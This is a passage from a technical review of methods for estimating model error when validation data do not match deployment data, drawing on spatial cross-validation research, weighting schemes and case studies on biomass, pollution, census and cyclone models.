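With no photographs from region C, this gives the earlier range of 3.7% to 18.7%. The width of this range is always $u$, and more labels from A and B would reduce only the sampling error in $r$. Including that error widens the range to roughly 2% to 20% at the 95% level.

If the team does not know how common night photographs will be, the interval widens again. Suppose these photographs could make up 5% to 25% of use, with A and B keeping their relative proportions. The error rate could then be anywhere from 3.3% to 28.3%, before accounting for sampling error.

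Assumptions about the model can narrow the range. If the team assumes that the classifier is no better at night than at dusk, its error at night is at least 10%, which raises the lower limit from 3.7% to 5.2%. If the team also assumes that the classifier is right at least half the time at night, the upper limit falls to 11.2%. The validation data support neither assumption, so the team should report the original interval as well. The interval from 3.7% to 18.7% may be enough for some decisions. A team that can tolerate an error of 25% can go ahead. If it needs an error below 2%, it already knows that the classifier is not good enough. If the highest error it can tolerate falls within the interval, it needs labels from region C.

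Comparing two models can be easier than measuring the error of either one. Suppose a second classifier has an error of 1% in A and 10% in B. Across those two regions, it lowers the deployment error by 0.6 points, but the unknown error at night could shift the difference by up to 15 points in either direction. If the team has unlabelled night photographs, it can run both classifiers on them. When the classifiers give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong. If they agree on 98% of the photographs, their night error rates differ by at most 2 points, which changes the deployment error difference by at most 0.3 points. The second classifier is then better by between 0.3 and 0.9 points, apart from sampling error, even though both night error rates are still unknown.

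These bounds require a loss that has a maximum, such as an error rate. When a model predicts a quantity, such as the number of plant species at a site, the squared error can be arbitrarily large. A single unsampled region then makes the upper bound infinite, unless the evaluator can say how large an error could be.

### When to withhold an estimate

In environmental mapping, some researchers withhold the error estimate wherever the data do not support one. Meyer and Pebesma (2021) proposed doing this outside the "area of applicability", the part of a map where the model could learn from similar data and its cross-validation error can be expected to hold. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) explain how to calculate this area in *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models*.

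The evaluator first puts the predictors, such as rainfall and elevation, on a common scale, and can give more weight to those that matter most to the model. The dissimilarity index of a location is based on its distance, in these predictors, from the nearest training point. The evaluator then sets a threshold using the distances between held-out points and the training data during cross-validation. A location beyond the threshold is less like the training data than anything cross-validation tested, so it falls outside the area of applicability.

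Meyer and colleagues illustrate the method with a map of plant species richness in South America, based on a small number of clustered survey plots. With random folds, the root mean square error was 24 species. It rose to 33 when they chose folds so that held-out plots were about as far from the training plots as the map's locations are from the survey plots. Even this more realistic figure applies only within the area of applicability, which excludes parts of the continent where predictor values differ too much from those at the plots.

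A single unusual training point can make all similar locations count as applicable, because the index depends only on the nearest training point. Meyer and colleagues recommend also reporting the local point density, which is the number of training points within the threshold distance of a location. In the photograph example, a user's picture of a dark road might be within that distance of one labelled photograph, and a daylight picture within that distance of hundreds. Both would be inside the area of applicability, but the dark road would have a local point density of only 1. An evaluator could withhold the estimate when the density is below some minimum, though choosing that minimum would be a matter of judgement.

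The rule's threshold comes from cross-validation, so it depends on how the folds are chosen. If the folds hold out whole clusters of similar points, the tested distances are longer, the threshold rises and the area of applicability grows without any new data. Distances, like densities, also depend on how the evaluator scales the predictors. Weighting predictors by their importance to the model makes the scaling less arbitrary, but a predictor that the model should use and doesn't will then have little effect on the index.

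An average over the area of applicability also describes only that area. If the area covers 70% of a map, the remaining 30% counts as unsampled in the bounds above, and an evaluator should report that unsampled share with the average.

The most serious limit is that the relation between predictors and outcome can differ even where the predictors are similar. An island may have the same climate and elevation as a well-surveyed part of the mainland but far fewer plant species, because few have ever reached it. Its dissimilarity index would be close to zero and its local point density high, so the rule would allow the mainland error estimate to be used there, even though the model could be badly wrong.

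## Simulated maps in which the true error is known everywhere

Nobody can check an error estimate for places that have no measurements. Environmental statisticians avoid this problem by treating a finished map as the truth. They pick points from it unevenly, as a real survey would, fit a model to those points, and estimate the model's error from those points alone. Then they compare the model's predictions with the whole map to get the actual error. Repeating this with many samples shows whether a method of estimating error is biased and how much its results vary.

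In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) took a 928 by 1,642 kilometre rectangle of the Amazon basin from an existing map of forest biomass, divided it into about 1.5 million cells, and repeatedly sampled 500 of them. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then predicted the biomass of every cell from 28 climate, relief, soil and satellite variables.

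The map doesn't have to be accurate for this purpose, but it may be easier to predict than the forest itself. In *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, De Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022) used maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe, and they acknowledge that such maps smooth out some natural variation. The soil map was itself made by machine learning, so a new model with similar predictors could probably reproduce it better than it could predict real soil. The sizes of the biases might differ in the field, but De Bruin and colleagues see no reason why their general pattern would.

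### Weighting by inverse sampling intensity

The natural weight for a measured point on a map, as noted earlier, is the inverse of the local sampling intensity. De Bruin and colleagues estimate the intensity $\hat\lambda_i$ at each point with a two-dimensional kernel. If $r_i$ is the model's error at point $i$ when that point is held out, the weighted root mean square error is

$$\widehat{\text{RMSE}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i r_i^2/\hat\lambda_i}{\sum_i 1/\hat\lambda_i}}$$

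This is the self-normalised estimator applied to squared errors.

Geostatisticians, who analyse measurements taken at points in space, had long used similar weights to average the measurements themselves. Mining companies drill more holes where they find ore, so the plain average of the samples overstates how rich a deposit is. Declustering corrects this by giving less weight to samples that are close together. In one common version, the geologist lays a grid over the site, gives every square that contains samples the same total weight, and divides that weight equally among its samples. Suppose six holes in one square average 5% metal, and single holes in four other squares average 1%. The plain average is 3.4%, and the declustered average is 1.8%. De Bruin and colleagues cite a 1989 declustering program by Deutsch as a forerunner of their method. They apply the same idea to a model's errors.

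Drilling where the ore is rich is preferential sampling, in which the choice of location depends on the quantity being measured. Declustering can correct for it only if the samples within each square are typical of that square. If a city places one pollution monitor in each district, always beside the busiest road, the sampling intensity is even and the weights are equal, but the monitors still provide little evidence about the model's errors in side streets. The simulations below do not test this problem, because their sampling locations depend on geography or on a variable that the evaluator has recorded, never on the predicted quantity.

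### The dispute over holding out whole blocks

In a clustered survey, a randomly held-out point usually has a training point close by. Nearby places tend to be alike (spatial autocorrelation), so the model can predict the held-out point well without having learnt anything useful about places further away. Spatial cross-validation prevents this by holding out whole blocks of the map, or by deleting all training points within some distance (a buffer) of the held-out point.

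A 2017 paper by Roberts and colleagues defended this approach. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, summarise the argument that a test is reliable only if the test points are independent of the training points. On this argument, test points count as independent only if they are farther from the training points than the distance over which values are correlated. The choice of evaluation strategy can greatly change a map's measured accuracy. For a map of forest biomass in central Africa by Ploton and colleagues, the model explained 53% of the variation under one strategy and 14% under another.

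Wadoux and colleagues reject spatial cross-validation because most maps contain many places close to training points, and the average error should include them. They argue that independence comes from choosing test locations at random rather than from keeping them far from training points. If an evaluator draws test locations at random from the whole map, the mean squared error at those locations is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error across the map, however similar neighbouring places are.

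Their Amazon simulation compared ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, spatial blocks and a buffer of 350 kilometres, just over the distance at which biomass values stopped being correlated. They drew 500 samples for each of three designs: a regular grid, a simple random sample and a clustered sample. Ordinary cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the first two designs but underestimated the error for the clustered one. Both spatial methods overestimated the error in every design, and the buffer was worse. A separate random sample of 500 test locations gave unbiased estimates with little variation.

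The buffered estimates were so high because the buffer tested the model more than 350 kilometres from its nearest training data. With 500 points scattered at random over this rectangle, the average location is about 28 kilometres from the nearest point, so the buffer's distance was over twelve times as far. For a held-out point well inside the rectangle, the buffer also removed all the training data from a quarter of the map.

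Much of the disagreement is about which error to estimate. A researcher who wants to use a model trained in the Amazon to map forests in the Congo needs to know how it performs far from its training data, and testing on large held-out blocks imitates that task reasonably well. But estimating the average error of the Amazon map requires test points at the same mix of distances from the training data as the map's cells. Wadoux and colleagues complain that some researchers claim to validate "the mapping model" rather than the map, without defining what that means, and then report the map's error anyway.

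The simulation supports their criticism of blocks and buffers when samples are spread over the whole map. It gives less support to ordinary cross-validation as a general substitute, because real surveys are often clustered and ordinary cross-validation was too optimistic on clustered samples.

### Five sampling designs on two European maps

De Bruin and colleagues, including all four people who wrote the Amazon paper, then looked for a better method for clustered samples. They drew 100 samples of about 5,000 points under each of five designs, from a map of biomass and a map of soil carbon. For every sample, they fitted a random forest and compared its estimated error with its real error over the whole map. The first two designs were a simple random sample and a regular grid. For the next two, they divided the study area into 100 compact districts and put more points in some districts than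 others. For the last, they moved the actual layout of the central African biomass data onto Europe, which left large areas without points.

| Sampling design | Ordinary cross-validation | Inverse-intensity weights | Spatial blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or regular grid | Close to the true error | Close to the true error | Too high |
| Moderate clustering (half the points in 20 districts) | More biased than weighting | Small bias | Too high |
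| Strong clustering (90% of the points in ten districts) | Too low | Too low, but by less | Too high |
| Strong clustering with gaps | Much too low in most cases | Much too low in most cases | Closest, but still biased |

For the two evenly spread designs, nearly all the ordinary and weighted estimates were within 10% of the true value, so weighting did no harm where it was unnecessary. The estimates from blocks for these designs were so far off that their range over 100 samples did not include the true value.

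It corrected only part of the bias under strong clustering, especially for soil carbon. The estimated intensities may be the cause. A kernel spreads the high intensity of a dense district over its borders, so points just outside appear better sampled than they are and get too little weight. De Bruin and colleagues also suggest that better intensity estimates could improve the result. A shortage of points in the sparse districts is an unlikely cause. If all 100 districts have the same area, the true importance weights are 0.11 in the ten dense districts and 9 in the rest, which gives an effective sample size of about 616. That is far below 5,000 but enough for a fairly precise estimate.

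In the design with gaps, the unsampled areas provided no errors to reweight. The block estimate came closest to the true error because the held-out blocks, like the gaps, were unlike the model's training data. This was partly luck, since an evaluator cannot tell from the sample how large the blocks should be to imitate the gaps. The estimate was still slightly too low for biomass and too high for soil carbon.

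De Bruin and colleagues also tried predicting the model's errors in unsampled places instead of reweighting the observed errors. They described statistically how the held-out errors vary over distance, simulated 500 complete error maps that agree with the observed errors, and averaged over these maps. When they let the spread of the errors depend on sampling intensity, this method did about as well as weighting in the designs without gaps. Deep inside a gap, however, it can only assume the average observed error, which is too optimistic if the model is extrapolating.

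They recommend ordinary cross-validation for evenly spread samples and weighted cross-validation for moderately clustered ones. Where the samples leave large gaps, they suggest collecting more data or leaving those areas off the map. They have no general way to calculate a confidence interval for any of the cross-validation estimates, so someone with a single sample cannot easily tell how much bias remains.

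### A simulation that rules out gaps

In *Correcting sampling biases via importance reweighting for spatial modeling*, Prokhorov, Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2023) tested the same kind of weighting under easier conditions. They drew 10,000 points from a mixture of 20 broad bell-shaped distributions over a square, chosen so that no part of the square was empty. They aimed to estimate the average squared error over the whole square.

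In the linear case, the true surface and the prediction were two random linear functions. This involved no model training, so the sampling could affect only the error estimate. In the mixture case, the true surface was a sum of bell-shaped bumps, and the prediction came from gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes. The table gives the average percentage difference between the estimated and true errors over 100 runs.

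| True surface | No weights | Weights from the known density | Weights from the estimated density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6.2% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Mixture | 3.4% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

Estimating the density lost almost none of the benefit in the linear case but about two fifths of it in the mixture case. These conditions suit a kernel estimate unusually well, because the density was smooth, there were only two coordinates and the sample was large. The bias was also small to begin with, and Prokhorov and colleagues say they do not know whether an error of this size matters for training a model.

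In very small samples, the weighted estimate was worse than the unweighted one. The weights came from the known density, so poor density estimates were not the cause. A few heavily weighted points made the estimate vary too much, as the theory of importance weighting predicts.

### When the validation sites are fixed

Many maps do not fit the usual theory, which treats validation and target inputs as random draws from two distributions. Burt, Shen and Broderick (2024), in *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings*, give the example of sea surface temperature, which scientists predict on a fixed grid and check against measurements from boats and buoys. In another of their examples, researchers need pollution predictions for 28 particular counties in the northeastern United States. A list of 28 counties has no density, so there is no density ratio to estimate.

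Burt and colleagues propose, as a minimum requirement for such cases, that the estimated error should approach the true error at the places of interest as validation sites fill the area ever more densely. The unweighted average fails because it is the same whichever 28 counties one asks about. Using only the validation site nearest to each target place also fails when there is just one target place, because the estimate is then a single noisy measurement of the loss, however close that site is. With a fine grid of targets, the nearest-site method weights each validation site by the area closest to it, another old form of declustering, and the noise matters less.

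Their solution averages over the $k$ nearest validation sites and chooses $k$ from the actual layout of the sites. The trade-off is easiest to see for a single target place. Suppose losses lie between 0 and $\Delta$, the expected loss changes by at most $L$ per kilometre, and the $k$th nearest validation site is $d_k$ kilometres away. By a standard inequality for averages of independent losses, the estimate is within

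$$L\,d_k+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}$$

of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term is the possible bias from using sites further away, and the second is the noise from using too few.

For example, suppose the loss is an error rate that can change by at most one percentage point per kilometre. With one validation site per square kilometre, the 95% bound is smallest when $k$ is about 240. With one site per 100 square kilometres, it is smallest when $k$ is about 24. The bounds are wide, at 17 and 55 percentage points respectively, because they cover the worst case.

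Burt and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the number of validation sites can work for every layout. For instance, a rule that uses the square root of that number would average 100 losses with 10,000 sites, but if nearly all the sites were on the other side of the country, most of those 100 would be too far away to be informative. Their rule, which minimises a bound covering all the target places, meets the requirement, and they report advantages on simulated and real data.

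The guarantee assumes that the expected loss changes gradually over space, which may not hold for a model that fails abruptly at a coastline. It also requires validation sites close to the target places, and Burt and colleagues say that extrapolation needs separate treatment.

### Distance as a measure of difficulty

In the setting that Burt and colleagues study, the prediction method can be a third party's physical model, built without local measurements. But when a developer trains a model on the same survey that supplies the validation points, a gap in the survey also makes predictions harder. Brenning and Suesse account for this by describing each prediction task by both the local conditions $x$ and the prediction distance $d$, which is the distance from the location to the nearest training point.

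The table gives an invented example in which the mean squared error is 10 near training points, 20 at middle distances and 30 far away.

| Set of tasks | Near | Middle | Far | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map itself | 50% | 30% | 20% | 17 |
| Random hold-outs in a clustered sample | 90% | 10% | 0% | 11 |
| Large spatial blocks | 0% | 20% | 80% | 28 |
| Hold-outs with buffers of various sizes | 30% | 40% | 30% | 20 |

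Weighting the last row by 1.67, 0.75 and 0.67 gives the map's value of 17. Weighting cannot recover this value from random hold-outs, because they include no far tasks, or from large blocks, because they include no near ones.

Brenning and Suesse therefore create the missing tasks before they calculate any weights. They hold out one observation and delete the training points within a buffer around it. By varying the radius, they can test the same observation at short, medium and long distances from the training data. They keep at least about 80% of the training points each time, since a much smaller training set would itself raise the error. The method can create new distances but not conditions the survey never sampled, such as high mountains.

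The weights then come from raking, the adjustment to known totals described earlier. One version matches only the distribution of distances. The main version, target-weighted cross-validation, also matches the distribution of environmental variables. The target totals for both distributions come from the map's grid. For comparison, Brenning and Suesse calculated importance weights with a classifier that distinguishes validation tasks from map tasks.

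#### Results for three kinds of sample

For their main simulation, Brenning and Suesse generated surfaces on a square. The predicted quantity depended on a west–east gradient, a second, patchier variable, and a random component whose variance was four times as large on the eastern edge as on the western. They ran 100 repetitions, each with 200 observations that were spread at random, gathered in ten clusters, or concentrated towards one end of the gradient. They calculated the true error from a grid of 10,000 locations.

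They evaluated a random forest and a form of kriging, which predicts a value from a trend and nearby points' deviations from that trend. The kriging model had the same form as the process that generated the data, an advantage that models of real data seldom have.

Ordinary cross-validation underestimated the error when samples were clustered or concentrated at one end of the gradient. Matching distances alone removed this bias for clustered samples but not for concentrated ones. Spatial blocks tended to overestimate the error, particularly for random and concentrated samples. Only two approaches were nearly unbiased for all three sampling designs and both models. Both combined buffered hold-outs with weights for distance and environment, one using raking and the other a classifier.

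A second experiment, which simulated the distribution of a species from 18 environmental variables, gave similar results. Ordinary hold-outs and blocks were biased, and only the two combinations of buffers and weights consistently reduced the bias for clustered and concentrated samples.

A model's built-in error estimate was sometimes good enough. The kriging model's estimate was nearly correct in most scenarios, which is unsurprising given its advantage. The random forest's estimate, which comes from testing each tree on observations left out of its training, was too low for clustered and concentrated samples, as was the estimate from ordinary cross-validation.

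#### The cost of matching more variables

Brenning and Suesse also tried matching more variables in finer classes, including two variables that had no effect on the predicted quantity. The table gives the effective sample size as a percentage of the full size.

| What the weights match | Random sample | Clustered sample | Concentrated sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | Over 90% | 80% | 99% |
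| Distance and the gradient, in five classes | Over 90% | 58% | 40% |
| Distance and four variables, in ten classes | 50% | 13% | 19% |

A high effective sample size, such as the 99% in the first row, is not evidence of a good estimate. In the concentrated sample, the distances already resembled those on the map, so matching them hardly changed the weights. The estimate was still biased because the weights did not account for the gradient. Matching both the distances and the gradient reduced the effective sample size to 40% but removed nearly all the bias.

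A random sample needs no weighting, yet the most detailed scheme still halved its effective sample size. Brenning and Suesse found that more detailed matching did not change the average error of the estimates over the 100 repetitions, but they had moved the weights of the extended and finer schemes slightly towards equality to keep them stable. The average error over many samples is also a poor guide to the risk for an evaluator who has only one. If the effective size of that sample is 13% of 200 observations, or 26, a few unusual observations can change the estimate substantially.

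The 500 buffered tasks in each repetition also came from only 200 observations. Testing an observation at several distances gives information about the effect of distance, but the same unusual measurement can appear in several tasks, so generating more tasks cannot replace collecting more observations.

### Choosing folds that match the map

Another way to get the right mix of distances is to choose the folds so that the held-out points already have it. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, do this with nearest-neighbour distance matching. Let $G_{\text{map}}(r)$ be the share of map locations within distance $r$ of a training point, and let $G_{\text{cv}}(r)$ be the share of held-out points within distance $r$ of a point in their training folds. The method looks for folds that minimise

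$$W=\int \big|G_{\text{cv}}(r)-G_{\text{map}}(r)\big|\,dr$$

The method first uses a statistical test to check whether the sample is clustered relative to the map. If not, it uses random folds. If so, it groups the points into clusters, merges these into the required number of folds, and calculates $W$. It repeats this for up to 100 different numbers of clusters and keeps the folds with the smallest $W$. A few large clusters give long distances, as spatial blocks do, while many small ones give nearly the same distances as holding out one point at a time.

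An earlier version by Milà and colleagues held out one point at a time and was too slow for large data sets. With 4,000 strongly clustered points, the newer version cut the time for choosing folds and training the models from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

Linnenbrink and colleagues tested the new method on a simulated surface covering Spain and Portugal, drawing 100 samples of 100 points under each of five sampling patterns. Its estimates were reasonably accurate for all five patterns, although they varied more than the older version's when clustering was strong. Estimates from random folds were too low for clustered samples. Those from spatial blocks were mostly too high and varied the most.

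A further test compared $W$ with the size of the mistake in each error estimate. $W$ explained 60% to 73% of the variation, depending on the measure of accuracy. This is useful because an evaluator can calculate $W$ without knowing the true error. More folds improved the match for evenly spread samples but worsened it for strongly clustered ones, because small folds cannot hold out enough neighbouring points to create long distances.

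Matched folds count every held-out point equally, so no single point dominates the estimate, but the evaluator can only use distances that the sample's layout allows. Weighting can balance several properties at once, but it may give some points very large weights.

The method matches only geographical distance, and Brenning and Suesse found it biased when samples were concentrated at one end of the environmental gradient. They found that a version matching distances between predictor values was biased in both designs with uneven sampling. The Iberian simulation did not include a sample concentrated along an environmental gradient, so the two sets of results do not conflict. Each team designed simulations around the problem its method addresses, so an independent comparison on new data would be more convincing.

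#### The 2026 repeat of the Amazon simulation

In their 2026 reply to both sides of the dispute, Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation with distance matching and added two designs, one in which the sample left some areas uncovered and one in which the model had to predict a region entirely separate from its training data. They argue that most real maps fall between filling in small gaps and predicting a new region, so neither random folds nor blocks can suit them all.

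Over 100 repetitions of each design, distance matching was reliable except for the separate region, where even matched folds and blocks gave error estimates that were too low. That region had conditions that appeared nowhere in the training data, so holding out more distant training locations could not reproduce them. When Linnenbrink and colleagues limited the comparison to the area of applicability, where predictor values resemble the training data, the estimates came closer to the true error. The error in the rest of the region remained unknown.

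The two camps agree on more than the title of the Amazon paper suggests. Linnenbrink and colleagues accept that only a probability sample of the map gives an unbiased estimate, and that spatial blocks give overly pessimistic estimates for evenly spread data. Wadoux and colleagues had already found ordinary cross-validation too optimistic for clustered data. The camps still disagree about how to proceed when an evaluator has a clustered sample and cannot collect a new one. For this case, the simulations support adjusting to the map, by weighting or matching, over using a fixed rule that ignores it.

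### Why the results may not carry over to images or text

All the simulations measured sampling intensity or distance in two-dimensional space. The models often had more than two variables, but the evaluator could still see the gaps in the sample on a map, which doesn't exist for photographs or sentences.

Data also become sparser as the number of dimensions grows. A result by Burt and colleagues for random validation sites shows that, apart from a slowly changing factor, halving the largest distance from any place to its nearest site takes four times as many sites in two dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in ten. A kernel estimate that works well for 10,000 points in a square is therefore not evidence that one would work for image embeddings with hundreds of dimensions.

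Distance is also a less reliable guide for images and text than for maps. Places a kilometre apart usually share a climate and a type of soil, including properties that nobody has recorded, whereas sentences that differ only by the word "not" may be close together in an embedding but need opposite answers. Brenning and Suesse suggest that their approach could extend to forecasts, using the time ahead as a measure of difficulty, or to networks, using the number of links between items. For images and text, an evaluator would first have to show that error rises with whatever distance the method uses.

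The nearest equivalent for data other than maps is to treat a large, fully labelled collection as the truth and hide most of its labels, as Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues did with their audio recordings. This tests weights in the embedding space where evaluators would use them. But the collection cannot include kinds of input that its collectors missed, whereas a complete map has a value for every cell, including cells that were never surveyed.

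## Case studies of what reweighted errors reveal

Evaluators working with real data don't have a complete set of correct answers for checking an error estimate. Case studies can still show how much a score depends on the weights or the choice of held-out data, and often why. They seldom show which of two scores is closer to the true error, unless the researchers also have labels for deployment inputs or created the gap in the data themselves.

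### A pollution map with a lower weighted error

Brenning and Suesse applied the methods from their simulations to a map of nitrogen dioxide in Germany. They had the average concentration for 2018 at 503 monitoring stations and needed predictions for the whole country on a two-kilometre grid. A random forest and a kriging model predicted the concentration from population density (a proxy for emissions), elevation, distance to the coast and two measures of terrain.

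Half the stations are in the 2% most densely populated areas, so the countryside is heavily under-sampled. Weighted estimates of the root mean square error were typically 15% to 35% lower than those from other methods, although one might expect weighting to expose large errors in the countryside. This was true of both raking and classifier-based weights, and of both random and buffered hold-outs.

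The reason is that cities were harder to predict. When Brenning and Suesse fitted a linear model, the variance of its errors was three times as high in urban areas as in rural ones. A rough calculation shows this difference is enough to explain the result. Suppose the mean squared error is 3 in the densest 2% of the country and 1 everywhere else. The plain average over stations is then 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1, or 2, while the average over the map is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 1, or 1.04. The square root of the map average is 28% lower than the square root of the station average.

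The typical map cell is also much further from a station than the stations are from each other, which would normally raise the map's error. The distance probably had little effect because about 70% of the variation in concentrations was too local for stations to have in common, so a nearby station did not help the models much.

Two other methods failed to correct the estimate. The kriging model's built-in error estimate was too high, which Brenning and Suesse attribute to the model assuming the same variance everywhere and learning it largely from urban stations. Choosing folds to match the map's predictor values also left the estimate too high, because the matching depended mainly on predictors whose distributions had hardly shifted.

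Nobody knows the map's true error, so the claim that the plain estimates are too high depends on this explanation and on the simulations. The weighted estimate had an effective sample size of only 63. If the errors are roughly normal, a root mean square error from 63 independent observations has a 95% margin of about 17% either way, so chance could explain a gap of 15% but probably not one of 35%. Correcting only for the surplus of stations in the densest areas would have left an effective sample size of about 262. The rest of the loss came from also matching distance and the other predictors, which suggests that some kinds of countryside have very few stations.

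The lower figure also applies only when every square kilometre counts equally. If 40% of the population lived in the densest 2% of the country (an invented figure), the rough calculation would give an error per resident only 5% below the plain estimate.

### A biomass map with two very different scores

The dispute over holding out whole blocks of a map drew heavily on *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), a study of central African forests by Ploton, Mortier and colleagues. They used inventories of 11.8 million trees from 113 logging concessions in five countries. After filtering, they had biomass measurements for 28,225 one-kilometre squares. They trained a random forest on nine satellite variables and 27 climate, terrain and soil variables, and tested it in two ways.

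| Test | $R^2$ | Root mean square error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 geographical clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the average everywhere | not given | 82 |

$R^2$ is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, so 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. The model accounts for about half the variation in biomass by the first test, but is barely better than predicting the average everywhere by the second.

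Ploton and colleagues reject the first figure because of the independence argument described earlier. Biomass was correlated over distances of up to about 120 kilometres, and a randomly chosen test square usually had many training squares much closer than that. But the gap between the two figures does not show which one is right for the map, which has its own mix of distances to the training squares.

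Ploton and colleagues also repeated the validation with buffers of increasing radius, and $R^2$ fell from 0.50 with no buffer to about 0.15 at 50 kilometres and close to zero beyond 100. Suppose that the error is 56.5 tonnes per hectare near surveyed squares and 82 far from them, and ignore the distances in between. The map's error would be about 60 if 90% of the forest were near a surveyed square, 70 if half were, and 80 if 10% were. This calculation averages squared errors rather than $R^2$, which cannot simply be averaged because it also depends on how much biomass varies among the test squares.

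The score of 0.53 is probably too favourable for the forest as a whole, because ordinary cross-validation was usually much too optimistic when De Bruin and colleagues simulated this survey's layout. All the test squares come from the same inventories, so neither figure is a good guide to how well the model performs outside logging concessions if the forest there differs from the forest inside them.

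Ploton and colleagues also found that a random forest using only geographical coordinates did about as well as the one using 36 climate, terrain, soil and satellite variables, a result that does not depend on the choice of target. They found too that those 36 variables could locate a square to within about 25 kilometres. The full model had apparently learned where each square was and predicted a value similar to its neighbours'. The same was true of a published world map of soil nematodes, which had an $R^2$ of 0.86 with 73 predictors and 0.8 with coordinates alone. Predicting from neighbours works reasonably well for filling small gaps in a survey, but it is of no use in a distant region and does little to explain what determines biomass.

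Weighting by the predictors alone would not have revealed this, because the model was failing on squares with familiar predictor values. When Ploton and colleagues discarded test squares whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data, the score still fell sharply with distance.

### Splitting a drop in performance into three parts

An evaluator with labels from both source and target can measure the target error directly and investigate why it is higher than the source error. The method by Cai and colleagues mentioned earlier divides the increase among three causes: a shift toward harder inputs of kinds common in the source, a changed relation between input and correct output, and inputs that were rare or absent in the source.

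Let $\mu_q(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ in the source and $\mu_p(x)$ its expected loss on the same input in the target. The two can be compared only for inputs that occur in both. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution with density

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

which is high where source and target are both dense and close to zero where either is sparse. The increase in loss is then

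$$E_p[\mu_p]-E_q[\mu_q]=\big(E_s[\mu_q]-E_q[\mu_q]\big)+E_s[\mu_p-\mu_q]+\big(E_p[\mu_p]-E_s[\mu_p]\big)$$

The first term changes the mix of inputs from the source to the shared distribution while keeping the source relation. The second keeps the shared mix and replaces the source relation with the target's. The last moves from the shared mix to the full target.

The evaluator again estimates these terms with a source-versus-target classifier. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, a source item's weight is the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and a target item's weight is the probability that it came from the source. These weights lie between 0 and 1 before normalisation, so they are much more stable than importance weights.

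The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, by three models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Training data and target | Harder familiar inputs | Changed relation | Rare or absent inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, used in Maryland | 0.8 (0.7) | 6.3 (1.0) | 1.4 (0.7) | 8.4 |
| Only people aged 25 or under, used on everyone | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.4) | 17.2 (0.3) | 17.4 |
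| Too many people aged 25 or under, used on everyone | 2.0 (0.8) | 0.3 (1.0) | 5.2 (0.6) | 7.5 |

Cai and colleagues created the shift in the first row by leaving education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, which affects their chance of having a job, so people who look identical in the remaining data have different chances in the two states. Adding education to the data raised the model's accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. A team with labels only from West Virginia could have reweighted them to match Maryland's population, but would probably have found a drop of only about two points, the sum of the first and last terms.

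In the second row, reweighting would have failed for a different reason, because the source contained nobody over 25. The zero for a changed relation covers only younger people, the only group in both data sets. When Cai and colleagues fitted a new model to people of all ages, accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. In the third row, the training data included some older people, and fitting the model with weights raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

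The division also depends on how the evaluator represents the inputs. Cai and colleagues examined two neural networks that classified land use from satellite images. The training images were from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later. One network was trained in the ordinary way and the other with DANN, a method that is meant to make the network's internal features look the same for old and new images. The ordinary network lost 7.4 points of accuracy, all because the mix of its features changed. The DANN network lost 7.0 points, of which 5.3 came from a changed relation between features and labels.

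The images and labels were the same for both networks. DANN had made the features of old and new images similar, but those features no longer had the same relation to the labels in both sets. Because the features were similar, a team that used them to estimate importance weights would find most weights close to 1. Its weighted score would hardly differ from the unweighted score, even though accuracy on the new images was seven points lower.

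Cai and colleagues caution that the line between the first and last terms can be somewhat arbitrary, although their qualitative conclusions changed little when they defined the shared distribution differently. The method does not work if source and target have no inputs in common.

### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

In most case studies, under-sampled inputs differ from the rest in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from the shortage of data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created the shortage themselves in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is a possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

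Sun and colleagues trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the weather, on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. They trained some versions on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For others, they removed tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three of five strength categories, either worldwide or only in the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They then tested all the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

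All versions of the model were about equally accurate on global weather. But Sun and colleagues report that the version trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. It had not learned enough about them from the weaker storms in its training data.

The global score barely reflects this failure because such storms cover very little of the globe at any time. If they accounted for 0.1% of all forecast values and the error there were ten times as large as elsewhere, the global average error would rise by less than 1%. Weighting could reveal the problem only if the validation data included some Category 5 storms.

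The versions with storms missing from only one region were more encouraging, showing some ability to learn from strong storms in one region and forecast them in another. Strong storms elsewhere may therefore partly make up for missing Atlantic ones, but this depends on storms behaving similarly in both places, so only a test on Atlantic storms can establish it.

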